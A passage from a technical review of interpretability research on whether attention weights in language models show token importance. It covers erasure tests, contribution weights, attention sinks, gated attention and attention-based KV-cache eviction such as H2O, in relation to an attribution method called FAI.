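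Erasing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random item, but the difference was often tiny. In models that attend to whole sentences, 84 to 90 per cent of the texts kept their predicted class after either erasure, although most texts had about ten sentences or fewer.

Serrano and Smith also erased items in ranked order until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking by attention often did better than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight did better still. In every model whose hidden states contained context from other words, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

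With an LSTM-like network, the experimenters often had to erase most of the text before the predicted class changed. They had to erase much less when each hidden state could draw on only a few neighbouring words, and with no context at all, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that much of the problem arises because information is mixed before the attention layer.

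### What counts as an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights separately for each text, without asking whether any trained model would produce them. An average film review has 179 words and the model predicts only one number from it, so it is hardly surprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

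They first checked whether the models needed learned attention weights. On a news classification task, a model with equal weights on all words reached an F1 score of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned weights. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1.) Shuffling weights that a model doesn't need is weak evidence about attention elsewhere. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

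They then trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the new model, $b$ is the original, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference in attention counts. This worked too, though the weights were less extreme. On film reviews, the new model's predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, while the divergence between their weights was 0.405. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should give pause to anyone who treats attention as the one faithful account of a prediction.

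Their best evidence for attention comes from giving the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the LSTM's ordinary weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the trained imitator's weights. Ordinary attention therefore tends to fall on informative words, but the test doesn't show that the LSTM's own prediction depended on them. The imitator could have moved information between hidden states. If it did, its weights would suit its own states and be useless for separate words.

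Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. A highlighted word can be a plausible explanation even if the model would have made the same prediction without that word. Using FAI to find the tokens that influence a solution requires faithfulness, so the critics' stricter standard is the right one.

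The results also depend on the task. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tried to explain why some studies found attention interpretable and others did not. According to the review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), they found that attention agreed with other importance measures and with human judgement in tasks that involve two texts, such as a passage and a question, but was not a faithful explanation in tasks with a single text. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training an imitator failed to produce different attention on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

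This doesn't settle whether attention measures a word's influence in two-text tasks, because Jain and Wallace found a correlation of only 0.20 between attention and gradients on questions about news articles. A model may depend on attention weights close to those it learned and still give high weights to some words that have little effect on its output.

### Why not measure the inputs directly?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone who wants to know which input words matter should use attention. Input saliency methods measure this directly and account for the whole computation from input to output. Researchers were even judging attention by how well it agreed with gradients, when they could have used the gradients themselves.

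One such method multiplies the gradient of the output $f$ by the input vector $x_i$:

$$\text{saliency}_i = \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input matters because a model can be sensitive to an input that contributes nothing. If $f = 5x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 4$, the gradients are 5 and 1, but the saliencies are 0 and 4. Another method sets a word's input vector to zero and measures the change in the output. Bastings and Filippova warn that the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, so its unfamiliarity, as well as the missing word, can lower the output.

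Many saliency methods also take little compute, since they need only one forward and one backward pass, even for a long worked solution. The causal mask stops a token from affecting predictions at earlier positions, so the gradient of the whole response's log-probability with respect to that token reflects only its effect on predictions from its own position onwards. A single backward pass therefore gives a gradient for every token, although a token's positive and negative effects on different later tokens can cancel.

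### Which points carry over to language models

The argument about mixed information is stronger for current language models. An LSTM classifier mixed information once, before its attention layer, whereas a language model mixes it again in every layer. FAI still attributes the attention at a position to the token that appears there, as the coloured reviews did.

Shuffling attention weights is less clearly harmless in language models than in text classifiers. Bastings and Filippova report that translation models get much worse with equal weights, whereas random weights barely affect text classification. A language model also has many attention layers, so changing the weights in one layer alters the queries, keys and value vectors in all later layers. In the classifiers Jain and Wallace tested, attention came just before the output, so they could change it in isolation.

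Serrano and Smith point out that a change in the predicted class is too coarse a measure for a language model, because almost any disturbance might change the most likely next token. They also leave open whether models with several attention heads would behave differently.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of redirecting attention in a more recent model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to continue lists of numbers in which the differences between neighbours repeat. One list includes 411, 417 and 409, so a difference of +6 is followed by one of −8. The list ends with 444 and 450, which also differ by +6, so the next difference should be −8 and the answer is 442.

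Chowdhury and colleagues swapped the keys of the positions corresponding to 417 and 409 from a chosen layer onwards, but kept their value vectors in place. This should redirect attention from 409 to 417, where the difference is +6, and make the model answer 456. Across 100 lists that the model had completed correctly, the swap made the alternative answer more likely and the correct answer less likely, though the correct answer remained the more probable of the two. Which position the model attended to therefore had a causal effect on the probabilities of the answers.

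They conclude that the value vector at 409 must also carry information about which difference comes next. Other positions might instead have copied the −8 before the swap took effect, or the swap might have redirected only some of the attention. Under any of these explanations, knowing only which position receives the most attention would not have been enough to predict the answer.

### From a weight to a contribution

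What a head adds to the residual stream depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. Kobayashi et al. (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore propose measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert A_{t,s}\,\tilde{v}_s \rVert$, where $\tilde{v}_s$ is the value vector after multiplication by the output matrix. A token with a high attention weight scores low on this measure if $\tilde{v}_s$ is short.

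Length still leaves out direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel each other, and neither length would reveal it. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, which appeared at ICML, measure how far each weighted vector points along the head's output $o_t$:

$$c_{t,s} = \frac{o_t \cdot A_{t,s}\,\tilde{v}_s}{\lVert o_t \rVert^2} = A_{t,s} \times \frac{\lVert \tilde{v}_s \rVert}{\lVert o_t \rVert} \times \cos(o_t, \tilde{v}_s)$$

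The three factors are the attention weight, the vector's length relative to the output's, and the cosine of the angle between the vector and the output. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The contributions to one position sum to 1, as attention weights do, but individual contributions can be negative or greater than 1.

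Suppose a position attends to only two tokens, A and B:

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Weighted vector | Its length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | (−1, 0) | (−0.8, 0) | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | (6, 4) | (1.2, 0.8) | 1.44 | 1.4 |

The output is (0.4, 0.8), and its squared length is 0.8. The dot product of the output and A's weighted vector is −0.32, so A's contribution weight is −0.32/0.8 = −0.4. For B the dot product is 1.12, so the contribution weight is 1.4. A receives far more attention than B. B has the longer weighted vector, but A's is still more than a third of the total length. By contribution weight, A reduces the output and B accounts for all of it.

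A second version compares each weighted vector with the combined output of all heads in the layer, so a head that adds almost nothing to that output counts for almost nothing. FAI weights all its global heads equally.

A small contribution weight doesn't prove that a token is unimportant, because the weight describes only the sum that leaves an attention layer, and the rest of the network determines how that sum affects the next token. Suppose one token adds (10, 0) and another adds (0, 1), so the output is (10, 1). Their contribution weights are 0.99 and 0.01. If later layers use only the second number, only the second token's contribution affects the prediction.

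### How closely attention follows contribution

Cunningham and Cirone fitted a straight line through the origin to predict contribution weights in Llama 3.1 8B from one or two of the three factors. With two factors, they used the product. The table gives the percentage of the variance in contribution that each fit explains on web texts:

| Factors used | All tokens | First token only | All except the first |
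|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 5.5 | 7.9 | 44.9 |
| Relative length | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Cosine | 3.6 | 51.8 | 2.8 |
| Attention × relative length | 48.9 | 15.7 | 57.9 |
| Attention × cosine | 30.5 | 61.1 | 83.4 |
| Relative length × cosine | 2.0 | 72.5 | 2.1 |

The 5.5 per cent is low mainly because of the first token, which receives a great deal of attention and contributes little. FAI never scores the first token, so 44.9 per cent is the fairer figure. It was only slightly higher on GSM8K, at 45.5 per cent. Attention is the most informative single factor for tokens after the first, but it leaves more than half of the variance unexplained.

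For the same tokens, adding the cosine helps much more than adding the length. Cunningham and Cirone conclude that direction matters more than length. When the first token is included, however, length helps more (48.9 against 30.5 per cent). Much of the benefit of the correction by Kobayashi and colleagues may therefore come from its effect on the first token.

On a logarithmic scale, attention weight correlated only weakly with the other two factors, relative length (−0.29) and the size of the cosine (0.15). Contributions are also more concentrated than attention. Excluding the first token, the average entropy was 2.61 for attention and 2.27 for contributions, roughly equivalent to an even split over 14 and 10 tokens.

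These regressions compare contribution weights with the factors used to calculate them, so all three factors together would explain 100 per cent of the variation by definition, whatever the model did with the result. The regressions show how far attention departs from contribution, but not whether either one predicts the model's output.

### Removing value vectors in four models

To test that, Cunningham and Cirone turned four measures into token scores and removed the value vectors that each score ranked highest or lowest. The score of a token at position $s$ is its average over all positions from $s$ to the end of the text, $T$:

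$$\text{score}_s = \frac{1}{T-s+1} \sum_{t=s}^{T} \gamma_{t,s}$$

When $\gamma$ is the attention weight, this score is almost the same as the version of FAI that Li and colleagues use in their analysis. The main difference is that the score is computed separately for each head, whereas FAI first averages the attention maps of the global heads. The experiment is therefore the closest direct test of FAI's basic idea, that tokens matter more when they receive more attention from later positions.

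The other three measures were the attention weight times the length of the value vector, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight. Cunningham and Cirone tested Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on texts from GSM8K and a collection of educational web pages. In each layer, they set a given percentage of the value vectors to zero and let the effects carry over into later layers.

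They measured the damage by perplexity, which shows how uncertain the model is about the actual next tokens. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to an even choice among eight tokens. If a score is good, removing the vectors it ranks highest should do a lot of damage, and removing those it ranks lowest should do little.

Contribution weights did best and raw attention did worst. Each added piece of information improved the ranking, and direction improved it most. Cunningham and Cirone state that contribution weights did best at every removal rate on every model and dataset, but they note a partial exception in their appendix for DeepSeek-7B on web texts. When they ranked vectors across the whole network instead of within each layer, the results were less stable and contribution weights had a smaller advantage.

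They also removed low-ranked vectors in Llama and tested the model on tasks such as exam questions, yes-or-no questions and working out what a pronoun refers to. With contribution weights, the model kept its normal accuracy up to higher removal rates than with the other scores. The accuracy results are useful because perplexity can rise when the model makes worse guesses about wording that don't affect the answer. But these tests cover only one model and only the removal of supposedly unimportant vectors.

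### What the removal tests leave open

Raw attention ranked last of the four scores, but all four contain the attention weight. The comparison also has no random ranking, so attention may still be much better than chance. Serrano and Smith did include a random order in their tests on classifiers, and attention often beat it.

The test also suits contribution weights unusually well. Setting $\tilde{v}_s$ to zero removes exactly $A_{t,s}\,\tilde{v}_s$ from the output. Measured along its original direction, the output keeps a share of

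$$\frac{o_t \cdot (o_t - A_{t,s}\,\tilde{v}_s)}{\lVert o_t \rVert^2} = 1 - c_{t,s}$$

In the example above, removing B leaves a share of 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, so the output points partly backwards. The winning score thus directly calculates the deletion's effect on the layer's output, while the other scores only approximate it. This carries through to the model's predictions, which is useful to know, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if someone changed the word in the text. When Jin and colleagues replaced words, weighting attention by the length of the value vectors made the predictions worse on Wikipedia questions.

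Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights so that the output would not shrink. Setting value vectors to zero includes no such correction, so removing many of them makes the model's attention outputs unusually small. Part of the measured damage may come from this shrinkage, which contribution weights are likely to predict well. Replacing each vector with an average value vector from other texts would be a useful check.

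Some of the advantage may also come from ranking heads rather than tokens. Attention weights sum to 1 in every head, including heads that add almost nothing to the layer's output. A raw attention ranking can therefore select many vectors in such heads, where deleting them has little effect. Cunningham and Cirone could separate the two effects by choosing tokens with each score and then removing those tokens from all heads.

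Cunningham and Cirone's most consequential choice was to protect attention sinks from removal. They treated a token as a sink if its vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector of the marker that opens the text. When they allowed the removal of sinks, deleting the vectors with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, while deleting those with the highest contribution weights did more gradual damage. Raw attention would have won this comparison under the rule that removing important vectors should do the most damage. They count the collapse against attention because they regard sinks as empty of meaning, although they also argue that sinks actively suppress other information. The ranking of the scores therefore depends on whether "important" means that the model cannot work without a token or that it needs the token's content.

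## Attention sinks: tokens that are read whatever they say

A language model can depend on a token without using its content. The clearest examples are attention sinks, which are usually the first few tokens of a text. Vig and Belinkov had already found that GPT-2 gives a lot of attention to the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named these tokens and tested what happens when they are missing.

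Chatbots can run out of memory in very long conversations. An obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent entries of the key-value cache. In several models, this works until the first tokens of the text drop out of the cache. The predictions then become useless, even though those tokens are far back and have little to do with the current passage.

### Deleting the first tokens and replacing them

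Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book with a cache of 1,024 tokens. The perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it held the book's first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones. When they replaced those first four tokens with four line breaks, the perplexity was only 5.60.

Deletion does so much damage because the softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.80 and three other tokens 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. If the first token's entry is deleted from the cache, the other weights become 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, five times what they were. The head then adds five times as much of these tokens' content to the residual stream, and something similar happens in many other heads. Line breaks at the start of the text attract the same surplus weight, so the other weights stay roughly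 where they were.

The damage varies a lot between models. Removing the first four tokens raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 9.59 to 3,360, but Falcon-7B's only from 12.12 to 17.90.

The line-break experiment would be weak evidence on its own, because the first four tokens of a book reveal little about the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They found that a few numbers in the residual stream, which they call massive activations, are at least a thousand times larger than the typical one. Llama-2-13B has only two, both at the first token. Setting them to zero in the layer where they first appear wrecked the model's performance, but replacing them with their averages over 100 texts made no difference, so they carry no information about the particular text.

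| Alteration in Llama-2-13B | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the first four tokens from the cache | 5.40 | 5,158 |
| Replace the first four tokens with line breaks | 5.40 | 5.60 |
| Set the two massive activations to zero | 4.88 | 5,729 |
| Set the two massive activations to their averages | 4.88 | 4.88 |

(The upper two rows are for the book, the lower two for Wikipedia articles.)

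A sink's influence on the model's predictions therefore depends on whether we remove the token or replace it. The first tokens are among the most influential in the text when measured by removing their entries from the cache, but replacing them with other tokens barely changes the predictions. High attention correctly predicts the damage from removal, but it does not show that the wording matters.

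### Heads with nothing to retrieve

Xiao and colleagues attribute sinks to the softmax, which makes attention weights sum to 1. A head must therefore put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token helps with the prediction. The first token is a convenient place because every later position can attend to it.

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, reproduced this in a model with one layer and one head. They trained it on sequences of characters in which each character usually depends only on the one before. But three trigger characters, "t", "e" and the space, are each followed by a copy of the character just before the trigger. The feed-forward step learned the ordinary transitions, and the head learned the copying. At a trigger, the head attended to the character it had to copy. Everywhere else, it attended to the marker that opens the sequence, whose value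 vector was the shortest, so the head added almost nothing to the residual stream.

Large models have heads like this too. Guo and colleagues found one in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the start marker otherwise. A large weight on the sink is therefore often a sign that the head is contributing little at that position.

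Massive activations help explain how the first token gets so much attention. Sun and colleagues found that most attention scores are negative, but scores for tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. The exponential in the softmax magnifies this difference. A token with a score of 1 gets 52 per cent of the attention even when fifty others each have a score of −3. In Llama-2-7B, massive activations appear in layer 2, and from layer 3 on, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them.

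Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to a single number in the input to one feed-forward step. The step produces them when this number is large enough or, in some models, small enough. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies several components that produce the sink in GPT-2, but finds that other models have sinks despite lacking at least one of them.

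### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues explain why a model might benefit from having many dormant heads. Each attention step mixes information between positions, and too much mixing makes the vectors at different positions more alike. A head that attends to the sink adds almost nothing, which slows the mixing. Larger models and those trained on longer texts should then need stronger sinks.

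To test this, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the vectors at other positions changed. The change spread much further without the start marker. They also counted the heads in the Llama 3.1 models that give the start marker at least 0.8 of their attention on average, and found 46 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 per cent in the 70-billion and 78 per cent in the 405-billion. Finally, they trained small models on the same number of tokens but with different text lengths. Almost no sinks formed at 128 tokens, but they became common at greater lengths.

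The word-change experiment is less conclusive than it looks, because removing the start marker can also break a model. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the marker always in first place, and removing the marker raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, or the perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. A model this badly disrupted may well react more strongly to a changed word for reasons unrelated to mixing. The results for text length are better evidence, because all those models ran under the conditions they were trained for.

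### Sinks that oppose other value vectors

The explanations so far treat the sink's value vector as close to zero. Cunningham and Cirone agree that it is short but found that its direction matters. Across layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's value vector had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with later tokens' value vectors, which had a similarity of about 0.2 with each other.

They argue that the sink cancels noise. A head that gives most of its weight to the sink still spreads a little over hundreds of other tokens. Because those tokens' vectors partly agree in direction, their small contributions add up. For example, if 0.1 of the weight goes to tokens whose vectors extend 1.0 along the shared direction, they contribute 0.10. If the other 0.9 goes to a sink whose vector extends −0.1 along that direction, the sink contributes −0.09, leaving a total of 0.01.

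Cunningham and Cirone tested whether the sink's vector has any effect by multiplying it by a factor between 1 and 0 in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity rose steadily as the factor fell towards zero. This suggests that the sink is more than a place to put surplus attention weight, since shrinking its vector should otherwise have made little difference. Scaling the vector is a cleaner test than deleting the cache entry because it does not itself shift the sink's weight to other tokens.

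The experiment shows that the model uses the vector, but not that the model uses it to cancel other vectors. Later layers may have adapted to a constant contribution from the sink, in which case removing that contribution would do harm whatever its direction. Replacing the vector with one of the same length at right angles to the other tokens' vectors would help distinguish the two explanations.

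Cunningham and Cirone also point out that a head's output is shortest when the sink gets somewhat less than all of the attention. They approximate the length of the output by

$$\lVert o \rVert \approx \sqrt{a^2 s^2 + 2a(1-a)\,g + (1-a)^2 r^2}$$

where $a$ is the attention on the sink, $s$ the length of its value vector, $r$ the average length of the others, and $g$ the average dot product between the sink's vector and the others. With $s = 1$, $r = 4$ and a cosine of −0.2, $g$ is −0.8. The output then has a minimum length of 0.91 at $a = 0.90$, compared with 1.00 when the sink gets all the attention.

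But the formula also makes the output shortest at less than full attention when the vectors are at right angles. With $g = 0$, the minimum length is 0.97, at $a = 0.94$. The formula gives a minimum of this kind whenever $g$ is less than $s^2$, so the dip is compatible with active opposition but doesn't require it.

Models that process sound and video provide some independent evidence that the direction matters. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink as contributing the same bias at every position, and reports better benchmark results after rotating the heads' outputs towards the sink's value vector.

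Dormancy and opposition are compatible, since cancelling stray contributions also brings a head's output closer to zero. Different sinks may also work in different ways. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) argues that similar attention maps can come from heads that suppress their own output or from heads that use a common position to share information. Attention weights alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

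### Models without sinks

If sinks exist because heads need a way to contribute nothing, a model that gives heads another way should not need sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by adding a gate to each head. The gate multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the residual stream at the reading position. The gate can therefore reduce the head's output to almost nothing, whichever tokens the head attends to.

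They trained several versions of a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token:

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Average size of the largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate for each head, depends on the reading position | 4.8% | 94 |
| Same for all heads, depends on the reading position | 30.1% | 286 |
| On value vectors, depends on the position read | 29.7% | 125 |
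| Separate for each head, same for every input | 36.4% | 471 |
| Separate for each head, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |

The last row is the best evidence for the dormant-head explanation. A gate that can at most halve a head's output leaves the sink almost intact, whereas one that can close removes most of it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) likewise finds that gates that depend on the current state of the residual stream suppress sinks, but gates that are fixed or depend only on the position or the token do not. Massive activations aren't necessary for a sink, since the gate on value vectors removes most of them but leaves 29.7 per cent of the attention on the first token.

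The model with the best gate also had a slightly lower perplexity than the one without a gate (5.76 against 6.03), so a language model can be good without sinks. The idea that sinks act as a brake on mixing could still be right, because a closed gate also stops a head from mixing. It is less certain how well the results extend to the largest models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the evidence for gating covers only models of up to 15 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

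FAI could be less reliable in a gated model than in an ordinary one. In an ordinary model, a dormant head puts most of its attention weight on the sink and little on the words of the response. In a gated model, the head can spread all its weight over those words and then close the gate. FAI would count this attention in full, although almost none of the content gets through. This could happen often, since the average gate value was only 0.116 in the version with the best gate.

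When each head has a single gate value $g_t$, the obvious correction is to multiply each attention weight $A_{t,s}$ by $g_t$ before averaging. A weight of 0.50 with a gate of 0.02 would then count as 0.01, and a weight of 0.10 with a gate of 0.80 would count as 0.08.

### Sinks that form later in the text

Sinks can also form inside a response, where they may be mistaken for anchors. Sun and colleagues found massive activations at the first full stop or line break in some models, and at further punctuation and words such as "and" and "of" in others.

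In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) discovered secondary sinks, which can appear anywhere in a long solution. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model that *Thought Anchors* examined, these tokens behave normally until layer 22. At that layer, a feed-forward step turns their vectors to point in almost exactly the same direction as the first token's vector, and later positions start attending to them as sinks. This lasts 2 to 22 layers, depending on the token. Wong and colleagues suggest that secondary sinks make up for the first token receiving its least attention in the middle layers, but leave open what effect these sinks have on the text a model writes.

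Wong and colleagues measure how strongly a token acts as a sink by averaging the attention it receives from itself and all later tokens. Their formula is nearly the same as FAI's, except that it averages over all heads in a layer. FAI therefore cannot distinguish a secondary sink from a token whose content is used later in the text.

A token's text does not always show whether it is a sink. In Qwen3-14B, the most frequent secondary sinks were line breaks and spaces, at about 20 per cent each, but the digits 0, 1, 2 and 9 together made up another 32 per cent. Qwen models split numbers into digits, so a digit with high FAI may be part of an important intermediate result or may only be a sink.

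How much this matters depends on the model. Wong and colleagues ran 30 solutions to competition problems, all written by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, through many models and counted the secondary sinks:

| Model | Secondary sinks in 30 solutions | Average per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 86 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 6,803 | 227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33,727 | 1,124 |

Li and colleagues first described anchors in Qwen3-4B-Base. The eight solutions for which they list peaks average 38 FAI peaks each, so three sinks in a much longer solution can't account for many of them. They also found a weaker version of the preplan-and-anchor pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, which had no secondary sinks. Secondary sinks therefore probably don't explain their main results, but FAI is likely to show many false anchors in the larger Qwen3 models.

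Ordinary punctuation is harder to judge. *Think in Sentences* (2026) reports that when a model trains on texts with a special marker between sentences, the marker receives far more attention than the average token on GSM8K, and more than full stops or line breaks. The marker has no meaning of its own and may act as a sink, but its position may also store a summary of the sentence, which later text would then use. The length of the value vector may help distinguish these cases, since *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only some sinks have value vectors long enough to affect the attention output much.

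### Correcting FAI for sinks

The simplest correction is to leave out the first token and keep the other weights unchanged. Rescaling them makes sense when sorting heads by distance, but it would be a mistake for FAI itself. If a dormant head gives 0.98 of its attention to the sink and 0.01 to some word, rescaling raises the word's weight to 0.50, even though the head hardly used that word.

Even so, sinks make FAI hard to compare between texts. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the strength of the sink in the middle and later layers varies with the prompt. If a word gets a quarter of the attention that doesn't go to the sink, its weight is 0.025 when the sink takes 0.90 and 0.10 when the sink takes 0.60. Ranking tokens within one solution is therefore safer than applying a fixed threshold to many solutions.

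Leaving out the first token does not remove later sinks. To find those, Wong and colleagues compare each token's vector with the first token's, using the same cosine threshold as Cunningham and Cirone. This takes little extra compute, since the forward pass that produces the attention maps also produces these vectors. It makes sense to apply the filter separately in each layer, because a digit that becomes a sink in layer 16 may have been an ordinary digit in earlier layers, and removing it from every layer would also discard the attention it received for its content.

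Excluding heads that mostly attend to sinks is more drastic. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) classifies 52 to 81 per cent of all heads in three models with about a billion active parameters as sink heads. It finds them in the same layers as heads with identifiable abilities, so choosing different layers would not avoid them. A permanent list of sink heads would also exclude heads like the one in Llama 2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text but active on code. It would be better to decide for each text, or even each reading position, whether a head is active.

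A head that attends mainly to one secondary sink has a high kurtosis, so it can look like a receiver head, even though kurtosis doesn't depend on how much attention goes to the prompt. *Thought Anchors* provides some evidence that receiver heads do more than attend to sinks, since disabling them reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads. This shows that the heads matter, but not that the sentences receiving most of their attention do. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had 75 secondary sinks in the 30 solutions, an average of 2.5 each, so one could apply the cosine filter and check whether the same sentences still receive the most attention from these heads.

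## Tests that delete cached tokens by the attention they received

Engineers have a practical reason to measure how much attention a token receives, because cached tokens take up a lot of memory. Every token a model reads or writes adds key and value vectors to the key-value cache in each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a token adds eight key vectors and eight value vectors, each with 128 numbers, in each of 32 layers. That makes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers per token, or about 131 kilobytes at two bytes each. A solution of 32,768 tokens takes 4.3 gigabytes. A server working on twenty such solutions at once needs 86 gigabytes for their caches, more than five times the size of the model.

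One remedy is to delete some of the entries, which engineers call eviction. Many eviction rules keep the tokens that have received the most attention, so testing these rules also tests whether attention identifies the tokens a model needs. The tests remove a token's information from the cache without changing the text, and usually measure the effect on the final answer.

### The H2O rule

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *H2O*, noticed that a small number of tokens collect far more attention than the rest, and called them heavy hitters. Their rule keeps the heavy hitters and the most recent tokens. Each time the model processes a new token, it does the following:

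1. It computes the new token's attention weights over the tokens still in the cache. These weights sum to 1.
2. It adds each weight to the running total of the token that received it.
3. If the cache exceeds its limit, it deletes the entry with the lowest total, but spares the most recent tokens. Half of the space is for them and half for the heavy hitters.

After position $t$, the total for a token at position $s$ is

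$$S_s(t) = \sum_{u=s}^{t} A_{u,s}$$

Deletion is permanent. If the cache has room for only three tokens, for example, the model has to delete one after processing the fourth, and no later token can attend to the deleted token.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a greedy choice of this kind scores close to the best possible choice, provided that each additional token brings diminishing returns. The score is a quantity such as the total attention the kept tokens received, and the proof does not establish that tokens with a high score are useful.

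### A total that grows with age

H2O's total and FAI are both computed from a column of the attention map. FAI averages the attention a token receives from later positions in a finished text. H2O deletes tokens partway through the text, so it can use only the attention each token has received so far. This works only if past attention predicts future attention.

A running total also never falls, which favours old tokens. Suppose the rule spares the latest 50 tokens and has to choose between these two:

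| Token | Tokens written since | Average weight so far | Total | Attention from the next 100 tokens at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| New | 60 | 0.010 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

H2O deletes the new token, even though it would receive ten times as much attention as the old one from then on. Ranking by average attention instead of the total would put the new token above the old one. Under uniform attention, the total is the column total calculated earlier, which is far higher for early tokens than for late ones.

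*Back from the Future* (2026) points out that deletion makes the advantage self-reinforcing. The surviving tokens share all the attention, so their totals keep rising, while a deleted token receives no more. FAI does not have this problem because it comes from a run with a full cache.

Zhang and colleagues report that when the cache held 20 per cent of the tokens, choosing which tokens to delete by their total past attention worked as well as using totals that included future attention. But most of their benchmarks need only a short answer, so this is weak evidence about solutions thousands of tokens long.

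### What a small loss of accuracy shows

The first results looked very good. On COPA, where each question has two possible answers, the 30-billion-parameter model OPT-30B scored 85 per cent with a full cache. Cutting the cache to a fifth and keeping only recent tokens lowered the score to 48 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Keeping heavy hitters as well, in a cache of the same reduced size, gave 84 per cent.

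But a cache of recent tokens also lacks the first tokens of the text, and deleting those attention sinks alone ruins some models' output. The heavy hitters almost certainly include the sinks, so much of the jump from 48 to 84 may come from keeping them. Zhang and colleagues also found that masking the heavy hitters made accuracy collapse, but that test has the same problem.

A fairer baseline keeps the first tokens and the most recent ones, regardless of their content. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, included this baseline in tests on 16 long-text tasks with half of the cache kept. LLaMA2-7B-chat averaged 30.0 with the baseline, 31.8 with H2O and 32.7 with the full cache. Attention therefore helped modestly in choosing which other tokens to keep.

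When accuracy barely falls after deletion, the deleted entries were either unnecessary or duplicated elsewhere, as the "25" in the jewel problem would be if the model had copied it into the entry for a full stop. The result doesn't show that every kept entry was influential. If 400 entries are kept, accuracy might depend on only 30 of them.

The arithmetic of a single head points the same way. Suppose the deleted tokens would have received a share $\delta$ of a later position's attention. Let $e$ be the weighted average of their value vectors and $k$ that of the kept tokens. The head's output would have been $(1-\delta)k + \delta e$. After deletion it is $k$, so the change is

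$$\delta\,(e - k)$$

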